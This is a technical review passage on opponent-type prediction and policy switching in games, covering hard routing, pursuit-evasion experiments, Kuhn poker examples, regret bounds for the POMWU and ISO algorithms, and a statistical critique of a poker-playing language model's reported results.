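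An ordinary bandit algorithm may lose a lot while it learns that the greedy policy is failing. The method in *Best of Both Worlds* avoids this by keeping expected losses within a constant limit. Over T rounds, its shortfall against the best fixed policy grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its winnings against a weak opponent can still grow in proportion to T.

In games where both players can gain by cooperating, the cautious option may need to discourage exploitation as well as limit losses. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) describes an agent that searches among several algorithms, each suited to one class of opponent. If the agent finds evidence that the opponent is exploiting it, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair division of the rewards, so the opponent has no incentive to keep exploiting it.

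## Why can a correct identification still select a poor policy?

Hard routing, which uses the policy paired with the most likely type, can perform poorly even when the agent identifies the type correctly. The most likely type may be less likely than the others combined, and a policy that does well from the start of a game may do badly when it takes over partway through.

### When several types remain plausible

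Suppose an agent correctly gives three types the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best response to the first type earns 10 against it and loses 10 to each of the others, while a general policy earns 4 against all three. Hard routing selects the response to the first type, which has an expected return of

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−10) = −2

The general policy would return 4. The agent is right that the first type is the most likely, but the specialised response is better only when that type's probability is above 0.7.

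Accuracy is also a poor guide because it counts all errors equally. In Kuhn poker, mistaking a maniac for a nit reduces a player's winnings by 7/12 of a chip a hand, averaged over both seats, while the opposite mistake reduces them by 5/12. If the two types are equally common, a player whose classifier is right 84% of the time and errs only by calling some maniacs nits wins 0.157 chips a hand. A player whose classifier is right only 80% of the time, but errs only by calling some nits maniacs, wins 0.167.

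Southey and colleagues warned that a best response to the opponent's most probable strategy can be a poor choice when other strategies are also plausible. The loss depends on how long the player remains uncertain, so the problem is most serious early in a match or when the evidence never distinguishes between the strategies.

Responding to the whole posterior is not always better than responding to a single strategy. It did substantially worse when Southey and colleagues played their agents against Vexbot, which adapts to its opponent. They suggest that the posterior stayed spread over strategies that called for very different replies, so the agent never settled on a focused response. They draw no firm conclusion because their model assumes an opponent who doesn't change.

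Operations researchers face the same problem when they use forecasts to plan. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, notes that more accurate predictions do not generally lead to better decisions, and reviews methods that take the later decision into account when training the predictor.

### Identification and return in a cooking game

*ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) measured both identification accuracy and return in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. The agent's teammate had one of five types, such as one that concentrates on plates, and the researchers trained a best response to each. The agent played the best response to the default teammate for 20 steps, identified its teammate's type, and then played the best response to the type it had identified for the rest of the 400-step episode.

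The table compares three ways to identify the teammate: Bayesian updating, logistic regression, and ReCollab, which gives a language model a description of the teammate's behaviour along with similar examples. Each cell gives the share of teammates identified correctly, then the average return. The oracle was given the teammate's type from the first step.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
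|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 81%, 119.2 | 69%, 200.8 | 58%, 133.6 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 129.6 | 69%, 200.8 | 81%, 140.0 |
| ReCollab | 92%, 120.8 | 77%, 181.6 | 96%, 146.4 |
| Oracle | 188.0 | 272.0 | 188.0 |

In the Asymmetric Advantage kitchen, the most accurate of the three methods had the lowest return, but the results varied enough between runs that this could be chance. In Coordination Ring, raising accuracy from 58% to 96% added only 12.8 to the return, which is also well within the variation.

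The Cramped Room results are more informative because the returns there varied less. Logistic regression identified the teammate correctly 96% of the time but returned 31% less than the oracle. If the agent had earned nothing during the first 20 steps or whenever it misidentified the teammate, but had otherwise earned at the oracle's rate, it would have returned about 171. It actually returned 129.6, so late and wrong identifications don't seem to explain the whole gap. The correct policy probably also did worse because it took over a kitchen that another policy had left in an unfamiliar state.

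In Coordination Ring, Wallace and colleagues also varied how long the agent waited before choosing a policy. ReCollab's return was highest with a 20-step wait and fell with longer waits. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a poorly matched pair can settle into habits that are hard to break.

### Policies outside their training positions

A best response trained from the start of a game is trained mainly on the positions that its own play leads to. If another policy plays the first 30 moves, the best response may have to continue from a position that never came up in training. Even a policy that is exactly optimal from the start of the game may not play sensibly in positions it would never reach. A policy learned by trial and error may also have had too little training in positions it rarely reaches.

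Robots have a similar problem when a user changes an instruction partway through a task. *DeRail* (2026) reports tests in which the robot receives the correct new instruction, so it has nothing to infer. One policy completed the new task in 90.0% of trials when the instruction changed at step 10, but in 34.4% when it changed at step 25. In the training demonstrations, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, and the policy tends to do the same whatever the new instruction is.

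Some of these failures may have occurred because the new task is harder from a later position. In another set of tasks, however, the researchers corrected the policy's actions by comparing them with the actions it would take under competing instructions. This raised its success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% without further training, so the robot could still have completed at least half of those tasks.

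Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, saw signs of this problem in a game where two drones chase a third, the evader. They trained two policies for the evader and a response to each for the pursuers. A classifier then chose between the responses during play. Against one evader policy, the pursuers won 60% of games when they used the matching response throughout, but only 45% when they started with it and let the classifier switch.

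Against the same evader, the classifier did help pursuers who started with the wrong response, raising their win rate from 3% to 28%. Over all four combinations of evader and starting response, the average win rate rose from 38% to 43%. Pursuers who used the correct response throughout would have averaged 70%.

The classifier was 98% accurate in training but slow to identify the evader in actual play. Kalanther and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which the pursuers never switched policies. Switching can therefore put both the classifier and the policies in positions they weren't trained on, and these win rates don't separate the two effects.

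### Nine pursuit policies and three ways to choose

The same group (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues) later compared selectors trained to identify the evader with one trained only on reward, in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (October 2026).

The game takes place on a 25 by 25 grid and lasts at most 100 steps. One pursuer flies above the buildings and has a wide view downwards. The other flies lower and sees less, but can look under trees and is the only one that can catch the evader. The pursuers share what they see, but they don't know the evader's starting point or destination, and obstacles often hide it. A capture earns 1 point, reduced by 1% for every step it takes, so a capture after 50 steps is worth about 0.6.

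The researchers built the policies by level-k reasoning, in which each player responds to an opponent who reasons one level less deeply. The level-0 evader mixes shortest-path movement with random movement, and the first pursuer policy responds to this evader. Repeating the process for both sides produced nine evader levels and nine pursuer policies, one trained against each evader level.

*Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) had proposed that an agent infer its opponent's level and adjust its own accordingly. Kalanther and colleagues tested this rule with two classifiers, and compared both with the reward-trained selector. All three could change policy at every step:

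- The offline classifier learned from recorded games in which both sides kept the same policy throughout.
- The on-policy classifier learned from games in which its own predictions chose the pursuers' policy. After each game, the researchers added the new positions to its training data, labelled with the evader's true level.
- The reward-trained selector learned by reinforcement learning which of the nine policies to use. It never had to name the evader's level.

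The on-policy method adapts DAgger, a technique from imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the original version. A learner acts, and an expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the correct actions. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far, which includes situations that its own mistakes led to.

The reward-trained selector returned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. These figures imply that on-policy training improved the classifier's return by about 8%. On-policy training also improved accuracy. The on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as a game went on, while the offline classifier became less accurate after about five steps.

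The kind of data used may not fully explain the difference between the classifiers. Based on the numbers given, the offline classifier trained on roughly 4 million recorded steps, while the on-policy classifier had a budget of 40 million.

The reward-trained selector only sometimes used the policy paired with the evader's true level. Late in the game, it did so no more often than a random choice among the nine policies, and sometimes less often. Its higher return therefore did not come from identifying the evader better and using the paired policy.

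It isn't clear why the selector chose other policies. It may have learned that the paired policy does badly in the positions it had reached. The evader's level was also hidden from it, so it may have chosen policies that do reasonably well against several levels, like the general policy in the three-type example. If all levels were equally common, a selector that used one such policy in every game would match the true level one time in nine. Kalanther and colleagues do not report how well the best single policy in the library would have done, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from switching.

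### An oracle that learns the type late

To separate the effects of not knowing the evader's level from those of switching policies, Kalanther and colleagues introduced a time-delayed oracle. It has one setting, the delay d:

- Before step d, it uses whichever policy a classifier selects.
- From step d onwards, it knows the true level and uses the paired policy.

With no delay (d = 0), the oracle uses the matching policy for the whole game. With a longer delay, it takes over a position that other policies have produced. Its return fell quickly as the delay grew, and at long enough delays it was lower than the reward-trained selector's. The researchers conclude that even with perfect knowledge of the level, the paired policy may not be the best way to continue.

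The decline fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. What the classifier did before step d also lowers a late oracle's return. If the pursuers have already lost sight of the evader, for example, even the best continuation will return less. As d approaches the length of the game, the oracle also becomes equivalent to the classifier, which was already known to return less than the reward-trained selector. The results at long delays therefore add little evidence for the explanation.

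The speed of the decline is better evidence, because an early reveal leaves most of the game still to play. A more direct test would stop many games at the same step, reveal the evader's level, and continue each game once with each policy. If one of the other eight policies often did better than the paired one, that would confirm the problem.

Kalanther and colleagues also checked that the choice of policy mattered. When the pursuers used one policy from the start, the policy paired with the evader won 32% more on average than the alternatives. The policies also acted differently in the positions that arose during switching. The average total variation distance between them was 0.55, meaning that 55% of the probability would have to move to different actions to turn one policy into another.

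These checks rule out a library of nearly identical policies. But the win rates apply only to games played from the start, and two policies can act differently in the same position without one being better than the other.

A policy trained directly on the pursuers' basic actions, without the library, achieved a similar return, but the reward-trained selector reached that level with 60% fewer training steps. That figure excludes the 340 million steps, across both sides, needed to build the library. Kalanther and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the directly trained policy also needs the level-k evaders to practise against.

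The evidence comes from one pursuit game in which the evader never changed level and always came from the set used in training. The selectors also trained with a known distribution of levels. If that distribution changed, a player with an accurate posterior could correct for it with Bayes' rule, but a selector trained on reward might need more training. Kalanther and colleagues acknowledge that their selector is harder to train than a classifier.

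### Would the same happen in poker?

The three-type example applies to poker unchanged, because it requires only uncertainty about the opponent. Whether a policy ends up in positions it wasn't trained on depends on when the agent switches policies and what carries over between hands.

Southey and colleagues compute a response before each hand and keep it until the hand ends. They also assume that, once both players' strategies are fixed, one hand has no effect on the next. Under these conditions, every policy starts at the beginning of a hand, as it did in training. If the agent knows the opponent's type, the best response to that type is then the right choice, no matter how many hands the agent has already played with other policies.

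Correct information about an opponent can improve a player's choices when each round of a game is separate. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on repeated hide-and-seek, in which each player chooses between two actions and the seeker wins if the choices match. Telling the model what its opponent believed raised the share of its choices that agreed with the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. The test covered only 54 decisions, but earlier rounds did not affect the model's position in later ones, so it could easily turn a good prediction into a good choice.

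For the pursuit result to carry over to poker, at least one of these conditions would have to hold:

- **The agent switches during a hand.** The new policy then inherits bets that it might not have made.
- **Chips carry over between hands.** Xia and colleagues used stacks of 100 big blinds in their six-player test. A policy trained only with stacks of that size might play badly after a few large wins or losses.
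- **Opponents react to earlier hands.** A policy trained against opponents who are used to its own style could face opponents who have adapted to a different one.
- **The policy itself uses past hands.** A network such as AlphaExploitem could receive a record of hands that another policy played, unlike the records in its training.

Switching between two equilibrium policies during a hand can make a player exploitable. In Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium policy with α = 1/3 bets with every king and calls with the queen two times in three. With α = 0, it passes with every king and calls with the queen one time in three. Suppose the player uses the first policy to open the hand and the second to answer a bet. A pass now rules out a king, but the player calls too rarely with the queen, so the opponent can profit by bluffing with every jack. The combination has an exploitability of 1/9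 of a chip a hand, although each policy on its own has an exploitability of zero.

How often the player should call with the queen depends on what they would have done with a king. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) explains that, more generally, the best strategy for one part of an imperfect-information game can depend on parts that play never reached.

One solution is to build each policy for the positions where it will take over. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) describes a three-player hold'em program from 2011 that used specialised policies in four common situations after one player had folded, and a base policy everywhere else. The program chose these specialised policies by the publicly visible state of the hand, not by the opponent's type. A similar library for opponent types would need policies trained from the positions where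 the program would switch to them.

Researchers could test whether switching policies between poker hands causes a loss by using a time-delayed oracle, which learns the opponent's type only after d hands. They would compare its winnings per hand from then on with those of an oracle that knew the type from the start. If hands are separate, the two should win at the same rate whatever the delay.

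## What does a wrong prediction cost in theory?

In the earlier Kuhn hand, the first player holds the queen and has passed, the opponent has bet, and the probability that the opponent is the maniac is 2/3. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling loses 2 against the nit and breaks even on average against the maniac.

An oracle that knows the opponent's type folds to the nit and calls the maniac, averaging 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 0 = −1/3. It still loses because it can't see the card. A player who could see the card would break even.

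Now suppose a player uses evidence from earlier hands to predict the type, then acts as the oracle would against the predicted type. The prediction is wrong with probability e against either type, and either mistake costs 1 chip.

| Rule | Average result | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −1/3 | 0 |
| Follow the prediction | −1/3 − e | e |
| Always call | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always fold | −1 | 2/3 |

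The oracle gap is the difference between the oracle's return and the agent's. Following the prediction beats always calling only if e is below 1/3, because always calling amounts to predicting "maniac" every time, which is wrong in a third of cases.

More generally, the oracle gap under hard routing is

Σ P(θ, θ̂) × [U(π_θ, θ) − U(π_θ̂, θ)]

where the sum runs over every pair of true type θ and predicted type θ̂, and P(θ, θ̂) is how often that pair occurs. If π_θ is not the best available policy against θ, as may have happened in the pursuit game, some terms can be negative. An agent can then earn more than this oracle.

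### How far to trust a belief

A player can limit the loss from a wrong prediction by trusting the prediction only partly. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) analyses what the player loses by doing this. It defines the missed opportunity as the largest oracle gap when the belief is correct, and the risk as the largest oracle gap over all beliefs, right or wrong.

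In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose this player gives weight λ to the best response to the predicted strategy and weight 1 − λ to the equilibrium strategy, which plays heads or tails with equal probability. The missed opportunity is then 1 − λ and the risk is 1 + λ. At λ = 1, the player misses nothing if the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction can turn a certain win into a certain loss, a gap of 2. At λ = 0, the gap is at most 1. Li and colleagues prove that every strategy with a missed opportunity of at most 1 − λ has a risk of at least 1 + λ.

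They extend the result to other one-shot games, but the limit is exact only for some of them. It is not exact in Kuhn poker, where the restricted Nash response to the nit does better than such a mixture. Their bounds for games with many steps are much looser. If rewards count for 10% less at each further step and the value of the game is zero, the upper bound on the missed opportunity exceeds the largest possible loss for every λ up to 0.99.

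### Change that a player can predict

Over many rounds, a player also has to learn what to do in each context. Regret measures the player's total shortfall against a comparison policy, so it depends on which policy is chosen. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game whose payoffs alternate. In even rounds, the top row has a payoff of 1 and the bottom row has a payoff of 0, whatever the other player does. In odd rounds, the two payoffs are swapped.

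A player who knows the pattern wins 1 in every round. Earlier bounds for changing games depend on how much the payoffs or the equilibria change between rounds, and here both change every round. These bounds therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the loss of a player who picks rows at random does too.

Capitaine and colleagues instead use contextual regret, which compares the player with the best fixed strategy for each context:

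R = Σ [c(wₜ, Zₜ) − c(π\*(Zₜ), Zₜ)]

Here wₜ is the player's mixed strategy in round t, Zₜ is the true context, and c is the average cost given what the other players did. π\*(z) is the fixed strategy that would have had the lowest total cost over the rounds with context z. In 100 rounds of the alternating game, the best single row wins 50 and π\* wins 100.

Contextual regret includes both the reward lost by mispredicting the context and the reward lost while learning what to do in it. If the player already has the best policy for each context, only the first loss remains, and contextual regret equals the oracle gap summed over the rounds. Like ordinary regret, it does not account for how the other players might have reacted to a different strategy.

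### One learner for each context

Capitaine and colleagues' algorithm, POMWU, keeps a separate learner for each context. A learner is a set of weights on the actions, plus a record of what each action cost the last time that context occurred. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the context.
2. Play from the learner for the predicted context, choosing action a with probability proportional to ρ(a) × exp(−η × last cost of a), where ρ(a) is the action's weight.
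3. Observe the true context and the cost of every action.
4. Update the learner for the true context by multiplying each weight ρ(a) by exp(−η × cost of a), and record the new costs.

The number η is the learning rate. Step 2 counts the last cost a second time, on the guess that the next cost will be similar.

Suppose a player faces the Kuhn decision above repeatedly, with losses halved so that the largest is 1. Against the nit, calling loses 1 and folding loses 0.5. With η = 0.5 and equal starting weights, a player who has met the nit once calls 38% of the time when next predicting a nit. After nine meetings, this falls to 8%. The 8% figure holds whether or not the player predicted those nine meetings correctly, because step 4 updates the nit's learner whenever the opponent was a nit.

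### The price of each mistake

Let K be the number of actions, m the number of contexts and L the number of mispredictions. All costs lie between −1 and 1. Capitaine and colleagues' Proposition 5 gives the bound

R ≤ [(5 + ln K) × L + m × ln K] ÷ η + η × (V + 4L) − S ÷ (16η)

V adds up the squared changes in costs from one occurrence of a context to the next. S does the same for the player's own strategy. A large change between contexts adds nothing to V, so the alternating game is no longer a problem. V can still be large if the costs keep changing within a single context.

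Proposition 8 applies this to opponents who may do anything. With a suitable η, regret grows no faster than

√(ln K × (L + m) × (L + T))

If the number of mistakes stays bounded, the bound is of order √T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. If the player mispredicts a constant share e of the rounds, then L = eT and the bound grows in proportion to T. Some linear growth is unavoidable when every mistake loses the player a fixed amount, as in the Kuhn decision.

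The bound makes mistakes look far more expensive than they are, however. The player updates the true context's learner after every round, so its weights develop exactly as they would with perfect predictions on the same sequence of costs. A misprediction changes only what the player does in that round, and this adds at most 2 to the regret. Total regret is therefore at most

m × ln K ÷ η + η × V + 2L

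With the best η, the first two terms sum to at most 4√(mT ln K). The table compares the two guarantees for two actions and a very long match. The figures are average regret per round, which cannot exceed 2.

| Misprediction rate | Proposition 5, best η | Simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 0.2 |

Proposition 5 gives no guarantee in this case when the misprediction rate is above about 4%. The simple count shows that the loss is at most proportional to the misprediction rate, which agrees with the single Kuhn decision.

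The proof of Proposition 5 also contains an error. It uses ln K as an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two strategies over K actions, but this bound is guaranteed only if the second strategy is uniform. For example, the divergence of (1, 0) from (0.01, 0.99) is ln 100, or 4.6, while ln 2 is 0.69. The proposition still holds, because the reasoning behind the simple count gives a tighter bound.

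### When mistakes stop

Capitaine and colleagues describe one case in which the number of mistakes stays bounded. The player sees some information before each round and has a set of candidate rules for predicting the context from it. If one rule is always right, the player can go with the majority of the remaining rules in each round, then discard every rule that was wrong. Each misprediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a player who starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes, however long the match. For an infinite set of rules, the limit is a measure called the Littlestone dimension, provided that dimension is finite.

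If no rule is perfect, the player can still keep its extra mistakes, compared with the best rule, to a number that grows roughly as √T over T rounds. For a Littlestone dimension of 5, five contexts and 20,000 rounds, Capitaine and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 760 extra mistakes. If the best rule is wrong in 5% of rounds, its 1,000 mistakes are added to these, and they grow in proportion to T.

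In poker, a Bayesian player who keeps seeing informative hands makes only a finite number of mistakes on average against an opponent who sticks to one of the types on the player's list, because the evidence accumulates. If the opponent instead has a 2% chance of switching style at random before each hand, the player keeps making new mistakes for as long as the match lasts.

### When everyone uses the algorithm

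If every player uses POMWU, their strategies change gradually, which makes each player's losses easier to predict. If the number of mispredictions is also bounded, each player's regret grows like T^(1/4) instead of √T, and the sum of all players' regrets stays bounded. A misprediction disrupts this because one player suddenly switches to another context's strategy, which changes everyone else's losses.

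For games that never change, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, have since replaced the T^(1/4) rate with a constant. If all N players use their algorithm, no player's regret ever exceeds

45 × (N + 1)³ × (16 + 4 ln K + ln² K)

For two players with two actions each, this is about 23,400. A standard √T guarantee is lower for roughly the first 400 million rounds. Players who never mispredict could run one copy of the algorithm per context, but the theorem doesn't cover mispredictions. These faster rates also don't apply to a poker player whose opponents use other methods.

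### A test on a road network

Capitaine and colleagues tested POMWU on a model of the roads of Sioux Falls, with 24 nodes and 76 links. Each of 91 agents sent goods between two points by one of the five shortest routes. One of five contexts, representing weather and road conditions, set the cost of each link. The agents predicted the context from ten numbers representing a forecast, and improved their predictor over 20,000 rounds.

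An otherwise similar algorithm that ignored the context accumulated contextual regret in proportion to time. POMWU's regret was much lower, and a growing share of it came from mispredicted rounds. The agents had largely learned what to do in each context, but their predictor was improving only slowly.

The network had 552 possible agents, but Capitaine and colleagues left out those whose longest route was much longer than their shortest, since the shortest was usually best in any weather. The test therefore shows the benefit of prediction only where the context matters. It also has no version of POMWU that knows the true context, so it doesn't measure an oracle gap. The simulation drew each context at random from probabilities that depended on the forecast, so even a predictor that knew those probabilities exactly would sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes would accumulate.

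### The same scheme in poker

Xia and colleagues applied this scheme to poker in February 2026 as Implicit Strategic Optimization, or ISO. Their model, their regret measure and their rule of playing the predicted context's learner but updating the true one are the same as in Capitaine and colleagues' paper, which they do not cite. Their bound is

R ≤ m × ln K ÷ η + 2L ÷ η + η × V′

where V′ adds up the changes in costs within each context without squaring them.

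| | POMWU | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each mistake | (5 + ln K)/η + 4η | 2/η |
| Changes in cost within a context | squared | not squared |
| Subtracts a term for changes in the player's strategy | yes | no |
| Average strategy used for equilibrium | one per context | one for all rounds |

ISO adds a smaller loss for each mistake, but still more than necessary. With η = 0.05 it adds 40, although the loss from a single round is at most 2. Xia and colleagues' proof is only a sketch. It assumes that a standard inequality holds for the correctly predicted rounds alone, but that inequality covers all the rounds on which a learner updates. It then adds 2/η for each mistake without deriving the figure. The simple count fills both gaps.

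ISO's bound leaves the changes unsquared, which makes it weaker when every player uses the algorithm. Strategies then move by an amount proportional to η each round, and squaring such small changes makes them much smaller. This is how Capitaine and colleagues reach T^(1/4). The same calculation with ISO's bound gives only T^(1/3), so the bound doesn't fully support Xia and colleagues' claim to recover the rates known for unchanging games.

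The theorem also doesn't cover the agent that played poker. That agent is a language model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares sampled actions and reinforces the better ones. Xia and colleagues assume an update rule that satisfies the standard inequality, and they don't show that GRPO satisfies it.

### Two notions of equilibrium

Both papers use their regret bounds to show that play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore. Capitaine and colleagues average the players' strategies separately for each context, which gives one plan per context. A player who switches to a different rule for choosing actions by context can gain at most the largest regret divided by T.

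Xia and colleagues average over all the rounds at once, which loses the connection between context and action. In the Kuhn decision, a player who always knows the type calls only against the maniac, two times in three, and has no contextual regret. The averaged plan also calls two times in three, but regardless of the type. It earns 2/3 × (−2/3) + 1/3 × (−1) = −7/9, while always calling earns −2/3. The player would therefore gain 1/9 of a chip by always calling instead of following the plan, although ISO's formula gives a possible gain of zero. The equilibrium result needs a separate plan for each context, as in Capitaine and colleagues' version.

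### Does poker meet the assumptions?

The bounds assume losses between −1 and 1. In heads-up no-limit poker with stacks of 100 big blinds, a player can lose 100 big blinds in one hand, so one unit of loss is 100 big blinds. Even by the simple count, a player who mispredicts 1% of the time could lose up to 200 big blinds per 100 hands, well over twice the loss from folding every hand. The bounds show how losses grow with mistakes, but they are too loose to predict a win rate.

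POMWU and ISO also need the true context after every round. Researchers who choose the opponents can supply it, and Xia and colleagues' poker environment records a context label at every decision. In ordinary poker, players see cards at a showdown but aren't told when an opponent has started to adapt.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner who sees the right answer only after predicting "yes", much as a poker player sees the opponent's card only after calling. Suppose that exactly one of an unlimited number of betting patterns is a bluff. A player who saw the card after every hand could fold until the bluff appeared and make only one mistake. But folding never reveals the bluff to a player who sees cards only after calling, so that player must sometimes call to check, and the expected number of mistakes grows like √T over T hands. If every pattern but one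 is a bluff, the player can call until the first mistake and make no more after it. Raman and colleagues prove, however, that the number of mistakes stays bounded when the set of possible rules is finite and one of them is perfect.

A player doesn't need to know the true context if it updates the learner it used, even though the prediction may have been wrong. Each learner then finds the best response to a prediction instead of to a context. In the Kuhn decision with e = 0.4, this player would learn to call whatever the prediction, which yields −0.67 chips, while POMWU would approach −0.73. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it compares the player only with the best use of the predictions, and the oracle gap can remain large. The player must also relearn if the predictor improves.

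The assumption that the player sees the loss for every action is harder to remove. *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (2021) explains that a player who sees only the loss for the decision they made cannot compute the loss for any other. *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games* (2023) describes methods that estimate the missing losses from the hands played. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) shows that learning with this limited feedback is at least as hard as a bandit problem.

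Abbadi and colleagues give standard regret rates against arbitrary opponents for a player choosing among K policies over T rounds. The rate is √(T log K) when the player sees the loss of every policy and √(TK log K) when the player sees only the result of the policy they chose. The second rate is larger by a factor of √K, which is 2 for a portfolio of four policies and 8 for the 64 deterministic policies of the second player in Kuhn poker.

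Mispredictions also do more harm with this feedback. If the player mistakes a maniac for a nit and folds, the maniac's learner receives only the loss from folding, which was already known. The simple count no longer applies, because mistakes also slow down learning. Capitaine and colleagues expect that their results can be extended to partial feedback, and Xia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

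The theorems also treat rounds as separate. Xia and colleagues record a context at each decision, but the loss from a call early in a hand depends on what the player does later in the hand. Treating a whole hand as one round and each prepared policy as one action fits the theorems better.

Both papers assume a finite number of contexts, and the player must learn separately in each context. With four policies and 20,000 hands, the learning part of the simple count is at most 0.07 per hand for five contexts, 0.25 for the 56 mixes of four styles among five opponents, and 1.07 for all 1,024 seatings. For continuous contexts, such as an opponent's exact bluffing rate, Capitaine and colleagues suggest rounding to a grid, but the regret can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the context. A few broad labels keep learning fast, but opponents with the same label still differ. Contextual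 regret doesn't count the winnings lost by treating them alike, because its comparison policy also uses only one strategy per label.

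## How close does predicted routing come to an oracle in experiments?

Xia and colleagues measured an oracle gap in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em using their agent ISO, which chooses its actions with the learner for the predicted context.

ISO is a small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters. Xia and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on records of expert play and on actions chosen by a solver, a program that approximates equilibrium play.
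2. They trained another model to estimate the long-run value of each action, so an action could score well even if it lost chips at first.
3. They used these scores as the reward in GRPO while the agent played against varied opponents.

Each result is an average over 10,000 hands with the players in different seats. In the main comparison, ISO won 15.8 BB/100, a PPO program won 5.6, the fine-tuned model from the first stage won 3.1, and a CFR program won 1.2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training for poker, all lost.

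### Four ways to use the context

A separate test compared four agents that used the context differently:

| Agent | Separate learners | Use of the context | Winnings, BB/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | none | 2.7 |
| GRPO with prediction | no | prediction is an extra input | 3.1 |
| ISO | yes | prediction selects the learner | 6.3 |
| ISO with oracle | yes | true context selects the learner | 6.8 |

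The oracle won 4.1 BB/100 more than the agent without context, and predicted routing won 3.6 BB/100 more than that agent. Routing therefore recovered 88% of the oracle's advantage. Xia and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 0.5 BB/100 gap to prediction errors.

The largest improvement, from 3.1 to 6.3, came when the agent both gained separate learners and began to route by the prediction. Comparing this agent with one that picked among separate learners at random would show how much the prediction contributes. Xia and colleagues say that random routing does not benefit from more predictable contexts, but they give no win rate for it.

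A small oracle gap can also mean that the oracle's information has little value. This oracle receives a context label, not the opponents' cards or policies. If the labels, which Xia and colleagues do not define, are crude, then knowing them perfectly adds little, and an agent can score close to the oracle while missing most of its possible winnings. Murgoci and colleagues use a stricter standard for AlphaExploitem, dividing its winnings by those of an exact best response to each opponent, but this comparison is possible only in small games.

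### When the predictions get worse

Xia and colleagues also corrupted a share of the predictions at random:

| Predictions corrupted | Winnings, BB/100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 13.9 |
| 30% | 10.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 |
| 70% | 2.1 |

Each extra 10% of corrupted predictions reduced winnings by about 1.9 BB/100, as we would expect if each wrong prediction loses a similar amount on average. ISO still won slightly more than the PPO program with half the predictions corrupted, but with 70% corrupted it won less than the fine-tuned model it started from.

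The corruption rate differs from the misprediction rate because the predictor makes its own mistakes even at 0% corruption, and a random replacement can be right by chance. It is also unclear from the description whether the corruption affected the predicted context or the input to the reward model.

The paper reports no accuracy for the predictor, although the poker environment records the true context. It describes a test that varied the misprediction rate directly, in which winnings approached the oracle's as errors disappeared. For the results, it refers readers to "Figure X", a placeholder for a missing figure. Readers therefore cannot match any published win rate to a known misprediction rate.

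### Results that do not fit together

ISO won 6.3 BB/100 in the context comparison and 15.8 elsewhere, and Xia and colleagues do not explain the difference. In another test, where they left out one stage of training at a time, the agent trained without GRPO won 9.2 BB/100, more than the oracle won in the context comparison.

With a simple reward for winning or losing in place of the reward model, the agent won 6.8. The context comparison may have used this simpler reward too, since its result of 6.3 is close. If so, it tested routing in a weaker agent and doesn't show how much routing contributes to the 15.8 result.

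The winnings by pot size are also inconsistent with the total. In pots above 50 big blinds, ISO won 0.060 big blinds a hand, or 6 BB/100. It won less in every category of smaller pots, so its overall average can't be above 6 BB/100. The overall averages for the other four agents in this breakdown also fall outside the range of their category averages. At least one set of figures must be wrong or use different units.

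Xia and colleagues say that they calculated standard errors across repeated runs, but the context comparison and the corruption test show none.

### How much could be luck?

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) tested a program called Pluribus in the same game, also over 10,000 hands, against five professionals at a time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8. This implies that results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of about 90 big blinds.

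If ISO's games were about as variable, each of its win rates has a standard error of 9 BB/100. Even the 15.8 in the main comparison is less than two standard errors above zero. The standard error of a difference between two agents that each play N hands is

90 × √(200 ÷ N)

which is 12.7 BB/100 for 10,000 hands. The 3.6 that ISO gained over the agent without context is well within this margin. To reach two standard errors, a difference of 3.6 needs about 500,000 hands per agent, and the oracle gap of 0.5 needs about 26 million.

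The 88% figure is therefore very uncertain. Even if luck affected each win rate by only 1 BB/100, the oracle gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 3 BB/100.

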